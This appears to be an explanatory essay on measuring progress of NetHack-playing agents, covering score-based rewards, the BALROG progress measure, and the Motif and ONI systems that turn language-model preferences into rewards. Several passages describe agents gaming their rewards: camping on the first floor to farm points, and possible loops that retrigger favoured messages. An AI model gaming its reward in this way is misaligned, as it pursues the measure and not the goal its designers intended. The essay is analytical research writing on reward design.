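| AutoAscend | Written by hand | 8,556 | 3.10 | 19,586 |

Adding the score reward raised the plain network's score by 83% and the length of its games by 63%. The hierarchical network's score and game length each rose by about two thirds. Neither network went any deeper. This time the agents learned to camp through training, surviving longer on the first floor and collecting more points there. Piterbarg and colleagues also tested larger networks based on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The score reward affected those much less, and their average depth stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 levels.

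The score reward may not be the only reason the heroes stayed on dungeon level 1. The networks kept imitating AutoAscend while they learned from the score, and AutoAscend stays on that level until its hero reaches experience level 8. A network that copies the bot's early play but dies before then never gets to the part where the bot goes down. The score reward made the agents better at this early phase and gave them little incentive to leave it.

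### Difficulty, the interface and the score

The agents' lack of progress toward winning may have simpler causes than the score. NetHack is extremely hard, and perhaps no agent of that period would have come near a win whatever its reward. Hambro and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the weak roles. They add that neural agents had trouble with credit assignment and discovering long-term strategies.

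ICLR Blogposts attributes more of the problem to the interface. Besides the unseen menus, it gives the example of throwing an item. The game asks which item to throw and lists letters such as "abh", and the agent has to match each letter to an object in its pack. Many agents are never shown the pack, and they are not told directly which role they are playing either. The researchers corrected these faults one at a time in small test rooms. In one, the agent had to pick the right gem from a pile, and in another it had to notice whether its ring protected against fire or cold before choosing an enemy. Agents learned these tasks with the improved interface. In the full game, the gain was modest, as measured by the number of map squares the agent discovered.

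Agents may handle items badly because of the interface, and a player who can't use items won't survive long in the deeper dungeon. But the interface can't explain why a hero stays on the first floor, because going down a staircase takes one keystroke and no menu. The 2020 baselines could do little besides move, search, kick and eat, and their monks and valkyries still reached about level 5. The interface is an even weaker explanation for AutoAscend's failures, because AutoAscend reads the game's menus, keeps track of its pack and uses nearly every kind of command, yet it also did not win.

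A stronger objection is that agents fail mainly because NetHack is hard, and experiments with imitation give this some support. If the score reward were the main obstacle, agents trained without it should have got further. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods by score, using random characters. Reinforcement learning on the score alone averaged 868 points. An agent that only imitated AutoAscend averaged 554, while AutoAscend's own recorded games averaged 10,105. Combining reinforcement learning with imitation raised the average to 1,282.

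More data did not close the gap. Piterbarg and colleagues varied the number of recorded games from 10 to 100,000, and the imitators' average score levelled off at around 1,000 points. A network with 99 million parameters did worse than one with 51 million. The researchers trained each network for only 48 hours on a single graphics card, so the results are weak evidence of what a much larger effort would achieve. Within that budget, the imitators could not reproduce even the bot's play near the top of the dungeon.

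Imitating AutoAscend doesn't entirely remove the influence of the score, because its makers designed the bot for a contest decided by median score. Recordings of human players are a better test. Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues collected 1.5 million human games from alt.org, including 22,000 wins, by players with all sorts of aims. An agent trained on these averaged 5.4 points. But the recordings show only the screen, not the keys the players pressed, so a second network had to guess the keys by comparing successive screens. It had learned to do this from random play, which covers very little of the game. The failure therefore shows how hard it is to learn from such recordings, but it doesn't show how far an agent would get with good human examples and no score reward.

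The same recordings show how a camper's results differ from those of people who win. AutoAscend's mean score is in the top 15% of the 48,454 human players in the collection, and its median is in the top 7%. Many of these people played only a few games, but even among those who had ever got beyond a beginner's score, AutoAscend ranks in the top third by mean and the top 15% by median. Yet it could not fetch the Amulet, and it won none of its 109,545 recorded games.

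The median human game ends with 836 points, but the mean is 127,218, about 150 times as much, because a few long, successful games account for most of the total. AutoAscend's mean is less than twice its median. It does moderately well in most games but never has one of the rare, very long games in which people win. Ranking by median rewards its consistency and doesn't penalize it for lacking those long games.

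NetHack's difficulty is enough to explain why nobody won in 2021, but not where the heroes spent their time. A different ranking would probably not have produced an ascension. RAPH's heroes stayed on level 1 because descending wasn't worthwhile under the rules, not because they couldn't find the stairs. The 2020 agents were much weaker than RAPH and still went several levels deeper.

The two explanations also depend on each other. Camping raises the score only because descending is so dangerous. If a hero could reliably survive on level 10, an agent could score more by going down to kill the stronger monsters there, which are worth far more points than jackals. The score therefore stops tracking the real goal at the point where the game becomes too hard for the agent. Measuring how much real progress the restriction prevented would require running the same program with and without it and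 comparing how far its heroes got towards the Amulet.

In December 2023, more than two years after the competition, Piterbarg and colleagues still described AutoAscend as better than every other NetHack agent. GPT-6 Astra's later win does not show how much difficulty, interface and score each mattered, because it differed from the earlier agents in ability, interface and goal.

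## Measures of progress other than the score

After the 2021 Challenge, its organisers asked for a measure that tracks a hero's progress through NetHack better than the score does. They suggested achievements that a program could check off along the way, as in Junethack, a tournament in which human players collect trophies for particular feats. Researchers have since tried several replacements, some of which only rank finished games, while others also serve as the reward in training.

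### Achievements

Each achievement counts only once per game, so repeating one earns nothing. A hero who keeps killing jackals on level 1 makes no progress through the list of achievements. The drawback is that someone has to choose the list and decide how much each entry counts.

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, and measured the percentage of the game's 22 achievements they completed. GPT-4o did best with text alone, averaging 33.1%, or about 7 achievements. All achievements count equally, so placing a table earns as much as finding a diamond.

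For NetHack, Cupiał and colleagues report how often their untrained language models reached certain milestones. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Milestone | With keystrokes | With ready-made skills |
|---|---|---|
| Dungeon level 2 | 13.3% | 71.9% |
| Dungeon level 4 | 1.3% | 28.6% |
| Dungeon level 6 | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| Dungeon level 8 | 0% | 3.6% |
| Dungeon level 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
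| The Oracle | 0% | 2.2% |
| The Gnomish Mines | 0.9% | 22.4% |

The last two rows contain information that a single number would omit. The Oracle is on the main route to the Amulet, while the Gnomish Mines are a dead-end side branch. GPT-5 with skills reached level 6 in 54% of its games and the Mines in 47%, but the Oracle in only 6%. So many of its deepest heroes were probably in the Mines, where going further down doesn't bring them closer to winning. Cupiał and colleagues use these milestones to describe results, not to train agents.

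### The BALROG progress measure

Paglieri and colleagues wanted one number between 0 and 100 for each NetHack game. They rejected the in-game score because winners' scores vary widely. Their replacement uses games played by humans, which Hambro and colleagues had collected.

1. For each human game, note the dungeon levels and experience levels the hero reached, and whether the player ascended.
2. For each dungeon level d, take all the games that got at least that far and work out what share of them ended in ascension. Call this share p(d).
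3. Do the same for each experience level x, and call the share q(x).
4. Set both shares to 0 at level 1, where every game starts, and count an ascension as 100%.
5. For an agent's game, look up the highest dungeon level and the highest experience level the hero reached, and keep the larger of the two shares.

For a hero who reached dungeon level d and experience level x, then,

progress = max(p(d), q(x))

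An agent's result is its average over several games.

Since every winner has been to the bottom of the dungeon, the same wins count at every dungeon level on the way down, and only the number of games changes. If W is the number of wins and N(d) the number of games that reached level d, then

p(d) = W / N(d)

A hero earns more credit for reaching a level that fewer people reach. The human collection has about 22,000 wins in 1.5 million games. If Paglieri and colleagues used all of it, the share of winners is already about 1.5% at the start of the game, on level 1.

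The best single game in the 2024 tests shows how the formula works in practice. Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing with images of the screen, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. It averaged 0.48% over five games, with a standard error of 0.48. These two figures can be equal only if a single game earned all the credit, so that game must have earned 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%. This gives

max(p(3), q(4)) = 2.4%

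though the averages don't reveal which of the two shares was the larger. About one in 42 of the human games that got this far ended in a win. Working backwards, 22,000 / 0.024 is about 917,000 games, or 61% of the collection, so most human games get at least as far as the best language model did in 2024.

Setting level 1 to zero distorts the bottom of the scale. A hero who takes the first staircase or reaches experience level 2 jumps from 0 to at least 1.5%. Going from dungeon level 2 to level 3 then adds less than 1 percentage point. Most language models have played in this range, so small differences between their results mainly reflect how often their heroes got past the starting point.

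### Results from 2024 to 2026

The early results are close to zero. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists OpenAI's o1-preview first with 1.57%, followed by GPT-4o with 0.37%. Four models have exactly 0%, which means none of their heroes left dungeon level 1 or gained an experience level in five games. Lack of knowledge only partly explains these results. GPT-4o correctly described the danger of rotten food when Paglieri and colleagues asked about it, but its heroes often died from eating rotten food.

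In September 2026, Cupiał and colleagues measured GPT-5's progress at 1.78% when it played with keystrokes and 4.64% when it played with skills. GPT-6 Astra's best game on the public leaderboard reached 20.61%. The formula above implies that about one human game in 14 gets that far.

These figures come from different conditions. Cupiał and colleagues always played a human valkyrie, one of the strongest heroes, whereas the human records mix all the roles. The number of games is often small, between 5 and 25 per task according to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page. The percentage at the top of Paglieri and colleagues' leaderboard is an average over six games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the 2024 text-only ranking with 32.64%, when no model averaged more than 1.6% in NetHack.

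### What the percentage means for an agent

A progress of 5% means that 5% of the human players who got as far as this hero went on to win. It is not the agent's own chance of winning, as AutoAscend's 109,545 recorded games show. The bot's median score was above 5,000 points, so at least half of its heroes must have got past the starting point, and each of these would be credited with at least 1.5%. If that were the bot's real chance of winning, it should have won about 800 times, but it never won.

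The gap is probably wider for an agent that dives. Most people who reach dungeon level 10 have a hero who gained strength and equipment on the way. An agent that runs down the stairs with a beginner's hero gets the same credit, although its hero is likely to die within a few hundred turns. This is an inference from how the curve is built, not a published finding. Testing it would require having a competent player take over heroes that agents had brought to level 10, then comparing that player's win rate with the win rate of people who reached level 10 themselves.

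Taking the larger of the two shares makes this worse, because it ignores whatever the hero lacks. It gives full credit to a weak hero who has dived deep and to a strong one who has barely descended. Taking the smaller share would penalise both, but it would also penalise careful players who deliberately keep their experience level low. It might be better to look up both levels together, for example by checking how often people won from dungeon level 10 with a hero at experience level 3. Few people have been in that position, though, so the estimate would rest on few games.

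The Gnomish Mines cause a similar problem. The formula uses the deepest dungeon level reached anywhere, so a hero on level 10 of the Mines gets as much credit as one on level 10 of the main dungeon.

Camping helps less under this measure than under the score. Most early experience levels require about twice as many total experience points as the level before, so a camper who kills twice as many jackals doubles the score but gains only about one experience level. Over a long game on dungeon level 1, the score rises steadily while the progress measure levels off.

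The percentages also depend on whose games were recorded. NetHack Scoreboard, which counts games on public servers, lists 40,941 ascensions in 9,154,365 games of standard NetHack, or about 0.45%, less than a third of the rate in Hambro and colleagues' collection. On a curve based on the Scoreboard's records, every agent would presumably get a much lower percentage for the same play.

### Do score and progress rank agents alike?

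Cupiał and colleagues report score, progress and depth for the same games, so we can compare the rankings. For the 14 untrained models with skills, the rankings by score and by progress are the same except that two pairs of adjacent models swap places. For example, Gemma-4-31B scored more points than Qwen-3.5-27B (569 against 529) but made less progress (3.21% against 3.41%). In both pairs the differences are well within the margin of error. By both measures, every model did worst with keystrokes.

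This agreement is weaker evidence for either measure than it looks. Both rise when the hero goes deeper and when it kills monsters, and all of these agents were near the top of the dungeon. Each game also lasted at most 5,000 steps, which left little time for camping.

A model can have a higher score and more progress than another without going as deep. Gemma-4-31B with keystrokes hardly ever left the first floor, averaging dungeon level 1.05, while the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B, with a mixture of keystrokes and skills, averaged level 2.36. Yet Gemma-4-31B had the higher score (171 against 104) and slightly more progress (1.45% against 1.37%). Its progress must have come almost entirely from experience levels, which its heroes gained by fighting on the first floor.

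The choice of measure matters even more for the training results. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with the change in score as the reward. This table shows the two models' average gains from training.

| Measure | Gain with keystrokes | Gain with skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 240 points | 415 points | 1.7 |
| BALROG progress | 1.5 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points | 1.5 |
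| Dungeon level | 0.38 levels | 2.7 levels | 7.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the ratio for dungeon level, where the gain with skills was 7.2 times the gain with keystrokes. On the progress measure, which Cupiał and colleagues call their main measure of human-like progress in NetHack, the gain with skills was only 1.5 times as large. The models with keystrokes learned mostly to survive and fight near the start. They gained points and experience levels without going much deeper, so their improvement showed in score and progress but much less in dungeon level.

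Training on the score raised progress in every case. With skills, Llama's progress rose from 1.59% to 3.45% and its dungeon level from 2.48 to 4.85. The score is evidently a usable reward for agents this weak, at least when going downstairs is a single ready-made action.

In one comparison, progress and score ranked two models differently. Cupiał and colleagues also had Qwen-3.5-4B imitate games played by a larger model before they trained it on the score. It then reached 5.25% progress, more than GPT-5's 4.64% without training, but scored fewer points (1,016 against 1,279). With so few games, the difference in ranking could be due to chance.

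### Measures that can train an agent

A measure used only to rank agents can mislead their developers, as the median score did in 2021. If the same measure becomes the reward, training adjusts the agent to raise it over thousands of games, and the agent learns to repeat any easy way of doing so. A reward also has to give the agent something to learn from early in training.

According to ICLR Blogposts, the BALROG measure is useful for ranking agents but too sparse for training them. It changes only when the hero reaches a new deepest dungeon level or a new highest experience level. A hero who dies on dungeon level 5 at experience level 3 has changed it at most six times. A reward based on it would also encourage diving, because the agent would get credit for depth regardless of the hero's condition.

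The score changes far more often, which helps explain why people still train on it. EnvCommons' *NetHack*, a ready-made training environment for language-model agents, rewards the change in score after every keystroke and sets a high score as the goal. Its games can last up to a million steps, long enough for an agent to camp if it can find food.

A post on ICLR Blogposts proposes both training and ranking agents by the reward from the scout task, which the hero gets for seeing new squares. This reward changes often and, unlike the score, has an upper limit, because the dungeon has a finite number of squares. A hero who has seen all of level 1 can get more reward only by leaving. In principle, an agent that maximised this reward would eventually explore every level, including the Astral Plane, where the hero can ascend. A fixed bonus for ascension would then give the agent a reason to finish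 the game. The post reports that agents trained this way got much further than score-maximising ones, but calls this a qualitative observation and gives no figures. In the 2020 baselines, monks trained on the scout reward reached about the same depth as monks trained on the score.

The scout measure might get an agent to the bottom of the dungeon, but the reward would then be about as sparse as before. Once the hero has the Amulet, they must climb back up through dozens of levels, many of whose squares they have already seen, so the agent would earn little until it reached the Elemental Planes.

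Another approach is to learn a measure of progress from expert players. *Learning About Progress From Experts* (Bruce et al., 2023) trained a model on expert games to estimate how much progress a player is making, then used the estimate as an extra reward to guide the agent's exploration. Nobody has to write down which achievements matter, and the agent can earn reward within the first few hundred steps, long before it reaches a milestone.

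Bruce and colleagues designed this estimate for training, so agents may learn to raise it without making progress, a risk the BALROG curve mostly avoids. The model was trained only on expert play, where certain sights accompany real progress. An agent may find situations that look like an expert's game but lack that progress, and the estimate could be badly wrong there. This is again an inference. Ranking agents by the estimate they were trained on would hide the problem, so finding it requires a separate measure.

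Researchers can also replace a single measure with separate tasks, each with its own test of success. Küttler and colleagues used their seven tasks both to train agents and to compare them. MaestroMotif, a later system that builds skills from a language model's feedback, was tested on a suite of such tasks. A task like "reach the stairs" is hard to complete by accident, and failing it points to a particular missing ability. But the most important tasks give agents the least reward to learn from, as the Oracle task showed in 2020, and an agent that passes every test may still be unable to combine the abilities in a full game.

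Cupiał and colleagues use seven small MiniHack tasks only for ranking. In one, the hero has to find a wand of death and kill a minotaur with it. GPT-5 succeeded in 28% of attempts with keystrokes and 97% with skills. In the hardest task, the hero must also get out of a maze before starving and cross a river of lava. GPT-5 succeeded in 25% of attempts with skills and never with keystrokes.

They also gave these tasks to Llama-3.1-8B before and after training it on the score in the full game. With skills, its average success rose from 56.5% to 61.8%. It became nearly perfect at finding its way through rooms and corridors, but it still never completed the hardest task, and it got worse at the task with the wand of death. The same training had raised its score, progress and depth in the full game, and none of those three measures reflected its decline in using the wand.

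## How a language model's preferences are turned into a reward

Bruce and colleagues learned their estimate of progress from recordings of expert players. Judgements about the game could also come from a language model, because language models train on internet text, which includes a great deal about NetHack. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of game messages, fitted a reward to its choices, and trained agents on that reward. This is a *preference reward*, an intrinsic reward (one added to the task's own reward) that comes from a language model's judgements about messages.

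The language model judges events in the game rather than playing it. *Motif*, a blog post from Mila, the Quebec research institute where some of the team work, explains that evaluating is often easier than generating. Playing would require a language model to interpret a map of symbols and choose among dozens of keystrokes, thousands of times in a row, while judging only requires it to know, for example, that killing a newt is better than bumping into a wall. Klissarov and colleagues also tried letting a language model choose the actions, but the agent made no progress, though they say more work on the prompt might have helped.

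The method has three phases. During annotation, the language model compares messages and chooses between them. During reward training, a small neural network learns to predict those choices. During agent training, a NetHack agent learns using that network's output as its reward, and the language model is no longer involved.

### Annotation

The researchers first needed a large stock of messages. They took the baseline that the team Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 had released during the 2021 Challenge and trained it on the in-game score ten times, for a billion steps each. After every 100 million steps of each run, they recorded 100 games. This gave them roughly 10,000 games and 10 million observations. They used only the observations, not the agents' actions or rewards.

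NetHack shows a message on only 10 to 20% of screens. The researchers formed 500,000 pairs of observations and counted a pair as a tie if its two messages were identical. This happened in 5 to 10% of pairs, often because both messages were empty. If they had picked screens purely at random, both messages would have been empty in most pairs, so the selection presumably favoured screens with text.

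For the other pairs of messages, the researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They prompted the model to describe NetHack and the goal of the game, then analyse and compare the two messages, and finally answer 1, 2 or None. A short program searched the model's text for the answer. If it found no answer, it sent the request again, and it dropped the pair if the second attempt also failed. About 90% of requests produced a usable answer. Allowing None reduces noise because the model isn't forced to pick a message when neither is informative.

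In one published example, the model compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It chose the first message, explaining that stairs suggest a way deeper into the dungeon and that a helmet might help in combat. But this staircase leads up. The choice may still be right, because a hero who has just come down the stairs arrives on a staircase up, but the message doesn't show whether that has happened. In another example, the model compared "It's solid stone." with an empty message and answered None, adding that the hero's surroundings, pack and current level would be more useful for judging progress.

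The preference reward depends partly on the in-game score. The messages come from agents trained on the score, and the default prompt tells the model to "prefer agents that maximize the score in the game", with killing monsters, collecting gold and descending as examples. To test the effect of this hint, Klissarov and colleagues also wrote a "zero-knowledge" prompt without it, so the model had to infer what good play is. Agents trained on the resulting reward still did well, though less well than with the hint.

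Three further prompts each replace the hint with a narrower instruction. The first is to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the second agents that go down the dungeon, and the third agents that fight. Each prompt also includes an instruction never to prefer the behaviours that the other two encourage. Finally, a reworded prompt keeps the default hint but uses "messages" instead of "descriptions" and adds a request for the model to comment on its uncertainty. This small change greatly altered the agents' behaviour in the Oracle task. All of these experiments use the same 500,000 pairs, and only the model's choices differ.

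Annotation takes the most compute. Klissarov and colleagues estimate in the notes to their code that the largest Llama 2 needs about 72 GPU hours to annotate 100,000 pairs. All 500,000 would therefore take about 360 GPU hours, or about two days on a machine with eight GPUs. They say that 100,000 pairs should be enough to roughly reproduce most of their results.

Their experiments with smaller datasets are consistent with this estimate. In one series, they removed every pair that included an observation from a high-scoring game. In another, they removed both the best and the worst games, which left less variety. Agents did almost as well when about 100,000 pairs remained, even if no game in the data had scored more than 700 points, but performance collapsed when only a few tens of thousands remained. Because each cut also made the dataset smaller, we can't tell whether the collapse came from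 the quality of the games or from having too few pairs.

### Reward training

The *reward model* is a neural network that takes a message as a string of characters and returns a number, r. It receives nothing else from the screen. Training adjusts the network until its numbers predict which message the language model chose. For two messages a and b, it treats the probability of choosing a as

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

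This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons that developers also use when they train chatbots on people's preferences. Suppose the network currently gives message a a reward of 2 and message b a reward of 0.5. Then

P(a over b) = e² / (e² + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82

so the network predicts that the language model will choose a about 82% of the time.

The training procedure minimises a quantity called the *cross-entropy loss*, which is small when the network gave a high probability to the choice that the language model actually made. For a single pair, the loss is

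- −ln P(a over b) if the language model chose a
- −ln P(b over a) if it chose b
- −½ [ln P(a over b) + ln P(b over a)] if it chose neither

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the language model chose a and 1.70 if it chose b. Choosing b pushes the two rewards strongly towards each other, because the network had given a fairly high probability to the wrong answer. If the language model chose neither, the loss is 0.95. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when both messages have the same reward, so every tie pulls the two rewards together.

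Klissarov and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the annotated pairs for ten passes and kept the other 20% to check its predictions. A message is compared with many others, and its reward settles at the value that best fits all of those comparisons. Because the network takes characters as input, it can give a sensible reward to a message that was not in its training data. For example, "You kill the gecko!" is spelled much like "You kill the newt!" and will probably get a similar reward.

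The size of a reward reflects how consistently the language model makes a choice. A gap of 1.5 between the rewards for two messages means that the model picks the higher-reward message about 82% of the time. The gap does not directly measure how much better the event is for the hero. If the model always preferred both finding one piece of gold and fetching the Amulet to walking into a wall, those comparisons alone would not show that the Amulet matters far more than the gold. The network could learn this only from comparisons with other messages. It could not learn it from the recordings at all, because no agent in them got anywhere near the Amulet.

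To see what the reward model had learned, Klissarov and colleagues used it to rank messages from held-out data. With the default prompt, the highest-ranked messages include "The door opens.", "You descend the stairs.", "You find a hidden door." and several about killing weak monsters. "Unknown command 'M'.", a message about kicking a kitten, and "You collapse under your load." rank near the bottom. A human player would agree with most of these rankings. The model also tends to rank long messages higher, which the researchers consider a flaw.

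Opening a door does not raise the score, but it often leads to a new room with gold, monsters or a staircase. The researchers call a reward for opening the door *anticipatory*, because it comes before the benefit. It makes credit assignment much easier, since the agent no longer has to trace later points back to the door.

### From the network's number to the agent's reward

The network's output can't serve as a reward unchanged, because training doesn't fix a zero point. The probabilities depend only on the differences between messages' numbers, so adding 100 to every number leaves them unchanged. But it would change the agent's behavior. If all the rewards were large and positive, the agent would gain by keeping its hero alive and doing nothing in particular, and if they were all negative, it would gain by getting its hero killed quickly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore subtract the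 average, so that an average message gets 0, and divide by the standard deviation.

They then apply a threshold and a penalty for repetition. If r(m) is the rescaled number for message m, the preference reward is

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times this exact message has appeared in the current game, including now, and it resets to zero when a new game starts. In the main experiments, β is 3 and the threshold ε is the median, so messages in the lower half of the ranking earn no reward. The threshold is there because the language model's judgements are noisy, especially about messages that matter little.

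A message with a rescaled reward of 2 gives the agent 2 the first time it appears, 2/2³ = 0.25 the second time, and 2/3³ ≈ 0.07 the third time. The next table compares the exponent of 3 with two lower ones.

| Exponent β | 2nd appearance | 10th appearance | Total after 1,000 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 2 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 15.0 |
| 3 (Motif's setting) | 0.25 | 0.002 | 2.4 |

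With an exponent of 3, the total reward for a message never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward, however often the message appears. If the exponent is 1, the total grows slowly but without limit, so an agent could still gain by triggering the same message many times.

The formula makes one form of camping much less rewarding. Killing the fiftieth newt adds as much to the score reward as killing the first, but under the preference reward, the first two kills yield nearly all the reward the agent will ever get from the message "You kill the newt!" After that, the agent gains more by looking for a different monster or an unopened door.

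The formula reduces the reward for repeated messages about real progress just as steeply as for repeated messages about newts. The hero must take dozens of staircases down to reach the Amulet, but the tenth appearance of "You descend the stairs." earns a thousandth of the reward for the first. The agent still has some reason to go down, because a new level will usually produce other messages that are new to that game.

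The count also depends on a message's exact wording. "$ - 3 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces." are separate messages, and each gives the full reward the first time it appears. NetHack often puts several events on one line, as in "You hit it. You are beginning to feel hungry.", and each combination has its own count. An agent can therefore get more reward by causing many slightly different messages than by repeating a single one.

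### Agent training

During agent training, the reward for each step is a weighted sum,

R = α₁ × preference reward + α₂ × extrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward comes from the task itself, such as the change in score. Klissarov and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1. They set α₂ to 0.1 for the score task and to 10 for the tasks with sparse rewards. In some experiments, α₂ is 0 and the agent learns from the preference reward alone. Those games continue until the hero dies, even after the hero reaches the task's goal.

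The weights make the two rewards very different in size in the sparse tasks. Finding the Oracle gives a reward of 50 in this version of the task, or 500 after weighting. A message with a rescaled reward of 2 gives 0.2 after weighting the first time it appears, so finding the Oracle gives as much reward as 2,500 such messages. But the agent can earn the small rewards from its first games, while it gets nothing for the Oracle until it finds it.

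The agent has the same design as the baseline that produced the recordings and trains for two billion steps. The researchers made one change to the game's controls, adding an action that makes the hero eat a random item from the pack, because the NLE had a command for eating but no way to choose most of the items there.

### Messages a player can produce at will

The reward model scores only the text of a message, so anything that makes a favoured message appear earns the reward. Many messages require something useful to happen, since the hero can't get "You kill the cave spider!" without killing one, but others are easy to produce. The table below shows messages from the top of the ranking for the default prompt and, for the other prompts, the messages that rose furthest compared with the zero-knowledge prompt.

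| Message | Prompt | How a player can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| "The door opens." | Default | Close an open door and open it again |
| "It's a wall." | Default | Walk into a wall |
| "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" | Default | Stand on the corpse and give the command to eat |
| "In what direction?" | Gold, descending | Give any command that needs a direction, such as kicking |
| "You swap places with your kitten." | Descending | Walk into the pet |
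| "Really attack the little dog?" | Fighting | Start to attack the pet |

"In what direction?" is at the top of the lists for both the gold prompt and the descending prompt. Klissarov and colleagues connect it with opening doors, which would explain why a language model treats it as a sign of exploration. But the game shows the same message when the hero is about to kick an empty floor, so a player can bring it up at any moment, on any level. The paper's main text calls the listed messages the "most preferred", while its appendix explains that they are ranked by how much their reward rose compared with the zero-knowledge prompt. The lists therefore show that these two prompts raised the reward for "In what direction?" more than for almost any other message, but not how large that reward was.

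The two questions about eating and attacking appear before the player has decided anything, so the agent gets the reward whether it answers yes or no. A language model that favors fighting might well prefer the message about attacking the dog, but an agent that asks to attack and then declines would also get the reward.

Some favoured messages don't depend on the agent's choices. "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol." is among the favourites for the default prompt, but the game produces it at random on certain levels. "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." became more favoured under the descending prompt, but it appears depending on the date on the computer's clock. Rewards like these add noise, though they don't teach the agent anything harmful.

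The threshold creates another weakness because every message below the median earns 0 instead of a negative amount, so the agent loses no reward for bad events. With the descending prompt, the language model favours "You can see again.", which appears when a blinded hero recovers. An agent whose hero goes blind and then recovers therefore gains reward overall, although the hero is no better off than before. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold discards meaningful information about bad events, but accept this loss to reduce noise.

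If the hero drops ten gold pieces and picks them up again, the score falls by ten and then rises by ten, so an agent rewarded for score gets no net reward. With a preference reward, the agent would lose nothing for dropping the gold and would be rewarded for the message that appears when it picks the gold up. The penalty for repetition limits how much reward the agent can get by repeating this, but the agent would still be rewarded the first time.

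### What happens without the penalty for repetition

An appendix to *Motif* reports that agents in the score task did about equally well over a wide range of thresholds and exponents. But when the exponent was 0, so that repeated messages kept their full value, training failed and the agents got stuck in "never-ending loops".

Klissarov and colleagues explain that the language model favours messages about armour and weapons, as a human player might, because these items make the hero stronger. In the score task, however, the agents kept seeking the items even though they had no commands for using them. The paper doesn't identify which messages sustained the loops. One plausible candidate is "You see here a runed dagger.", which is among the default favourites and appears each time the hero steps onto the dagger's square. Without the penalty, an agent could earn the full reward repeatedly by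 stepping off the dagger and back on.

This is the closest that either *Motif* or its successor ONI comes to documenting agents that produce messages for the sake of the reward. Neither reports an agent that learned to trigger "In what direction?" or another easy message repeatedly. The code released by Klissarov and colleagues includes a script that lists the top messages in each game, so anyone who retrains the agents could look for this behaviour.

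The appendix also reports that agents scored highest when α₂, the weight on the score, was about as large as α₁. As the researchers raised α₂ further, scores fell until they matched those of agents trained without the preference reward.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested whether the language model's judgements matter by training agents with a reward of 1 for every message, regardless of what it said. These agents did not score significantly higher than agents trained on the score alone, and they made no meaningful progress in the Oracle task. The benefit of the preference reward must therefore come largely from which messages it favours, so it is more important that those messages reflect real events.

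### ONI: collecting judgements during play

Motif needs recordings of play made in advance, and Klissarov and colleagues made theirs with agents trained on the score. Motif is meant to help when rewards are sparse, but many sparse tasks have no convenient score to train the first agents on. Making the recordings also takes at least a billion extra steps of play. The reward model doesn't change once agent training begins, so it has to extrapolate to any message that the recorded agents did not encounter.

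In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) propose ONI, a system that needs no recordings. The language model judges messages from the agent's own games while the agent is still learning, and the reward changes as the judgements arrive. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 because they had found that the 70-billion-parameter version did not produce noticeably better agents.

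A language model is far slower than NetHack. ONI's agents play about 30,000 steps a second. In two billion steps, which take about 20 hours, the language model labels roughly 810,000 messages, equal to about 0.04% of the number of steps. At that rate, it would need more than five years to judge every step separately. Zheng and colleagues therefore run the language model on a separate computer, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. In two of ONI's three versions, unlabeled messages go into a queue, and the model labels the most recent first.

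The researchers compare three ways of turning these judgements into a reward. In the simplest, which they call *retrieval*, the language model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the system saves the labels in a table. The agent earns 1 when it gets a message labelled helpful, and 0 when the message is labelled unhelpful or has no label yet.

Retrieval needs no reward model, which would have to be trained and might misclassify messages. But each label applies only to one exact wording. Even after the language model labels "You kill the newt!" as helpful, the agent earns nothing for "You kill the gecko!" until that message has its own label. The system labels each message only once, so a mistaken label stays in the table for the whole run. Retrieval still worked well, probably because a few helpful messages account for much of the early game.

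With *classification*, a small network learns from the same labels to estimate the probability that a message is helpful. The agent earns 1 if the probability is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The network can detect that the message about the gecko resembles the one about the newt, and it did slightly better than retrieval on every task. It can also misclassify a message that only resembles a helpful one. Like retrieval, it gives the same reward for a few pieces of gold as for a rare artifact.

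*Ranking* is closest to Motif. The language model compares two messages at a time, and a reward model learns from its choices using the same loss as Motif. In principle, the agent can then earn more for an artifact than for a little gold. But the language model has to analyse two messages for every answer, so it gives fewer answers. The system also has to keep updating the average and standard deviation of the reward model's outputs, since the collection of messages keeps growing. A message earns a reward only if its output is about two standard deviations above the average, which is a much stricter threshold than Motif's median.

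Ranking also depended on how Zheng and colleagues chose the pairs of messages. The agents failed to learn when the pairs came from a set of about 70,000 messages in which each distinct message appeared only once. They learned normally when the researchers kept every appearance, so that common messages came up in many pairs. The researchers suspect that the first method hardly ever compared the empty message with anything. The agent gets that message on most steps, so the reward model has to judge it reliably. Even when ranking worked, it had no clear advantage over classification. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it may help more later in the game, where messages vary more.

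The prompt for retrieval and classification again names the score as the aim and includes four examples of how to label messages. One of them marks "You hear someone counting money." as extremely helpful because it means there is gold nearby. But the gold is in a closed vault somewhere on the level, and the hero can hear the sound while standing still.

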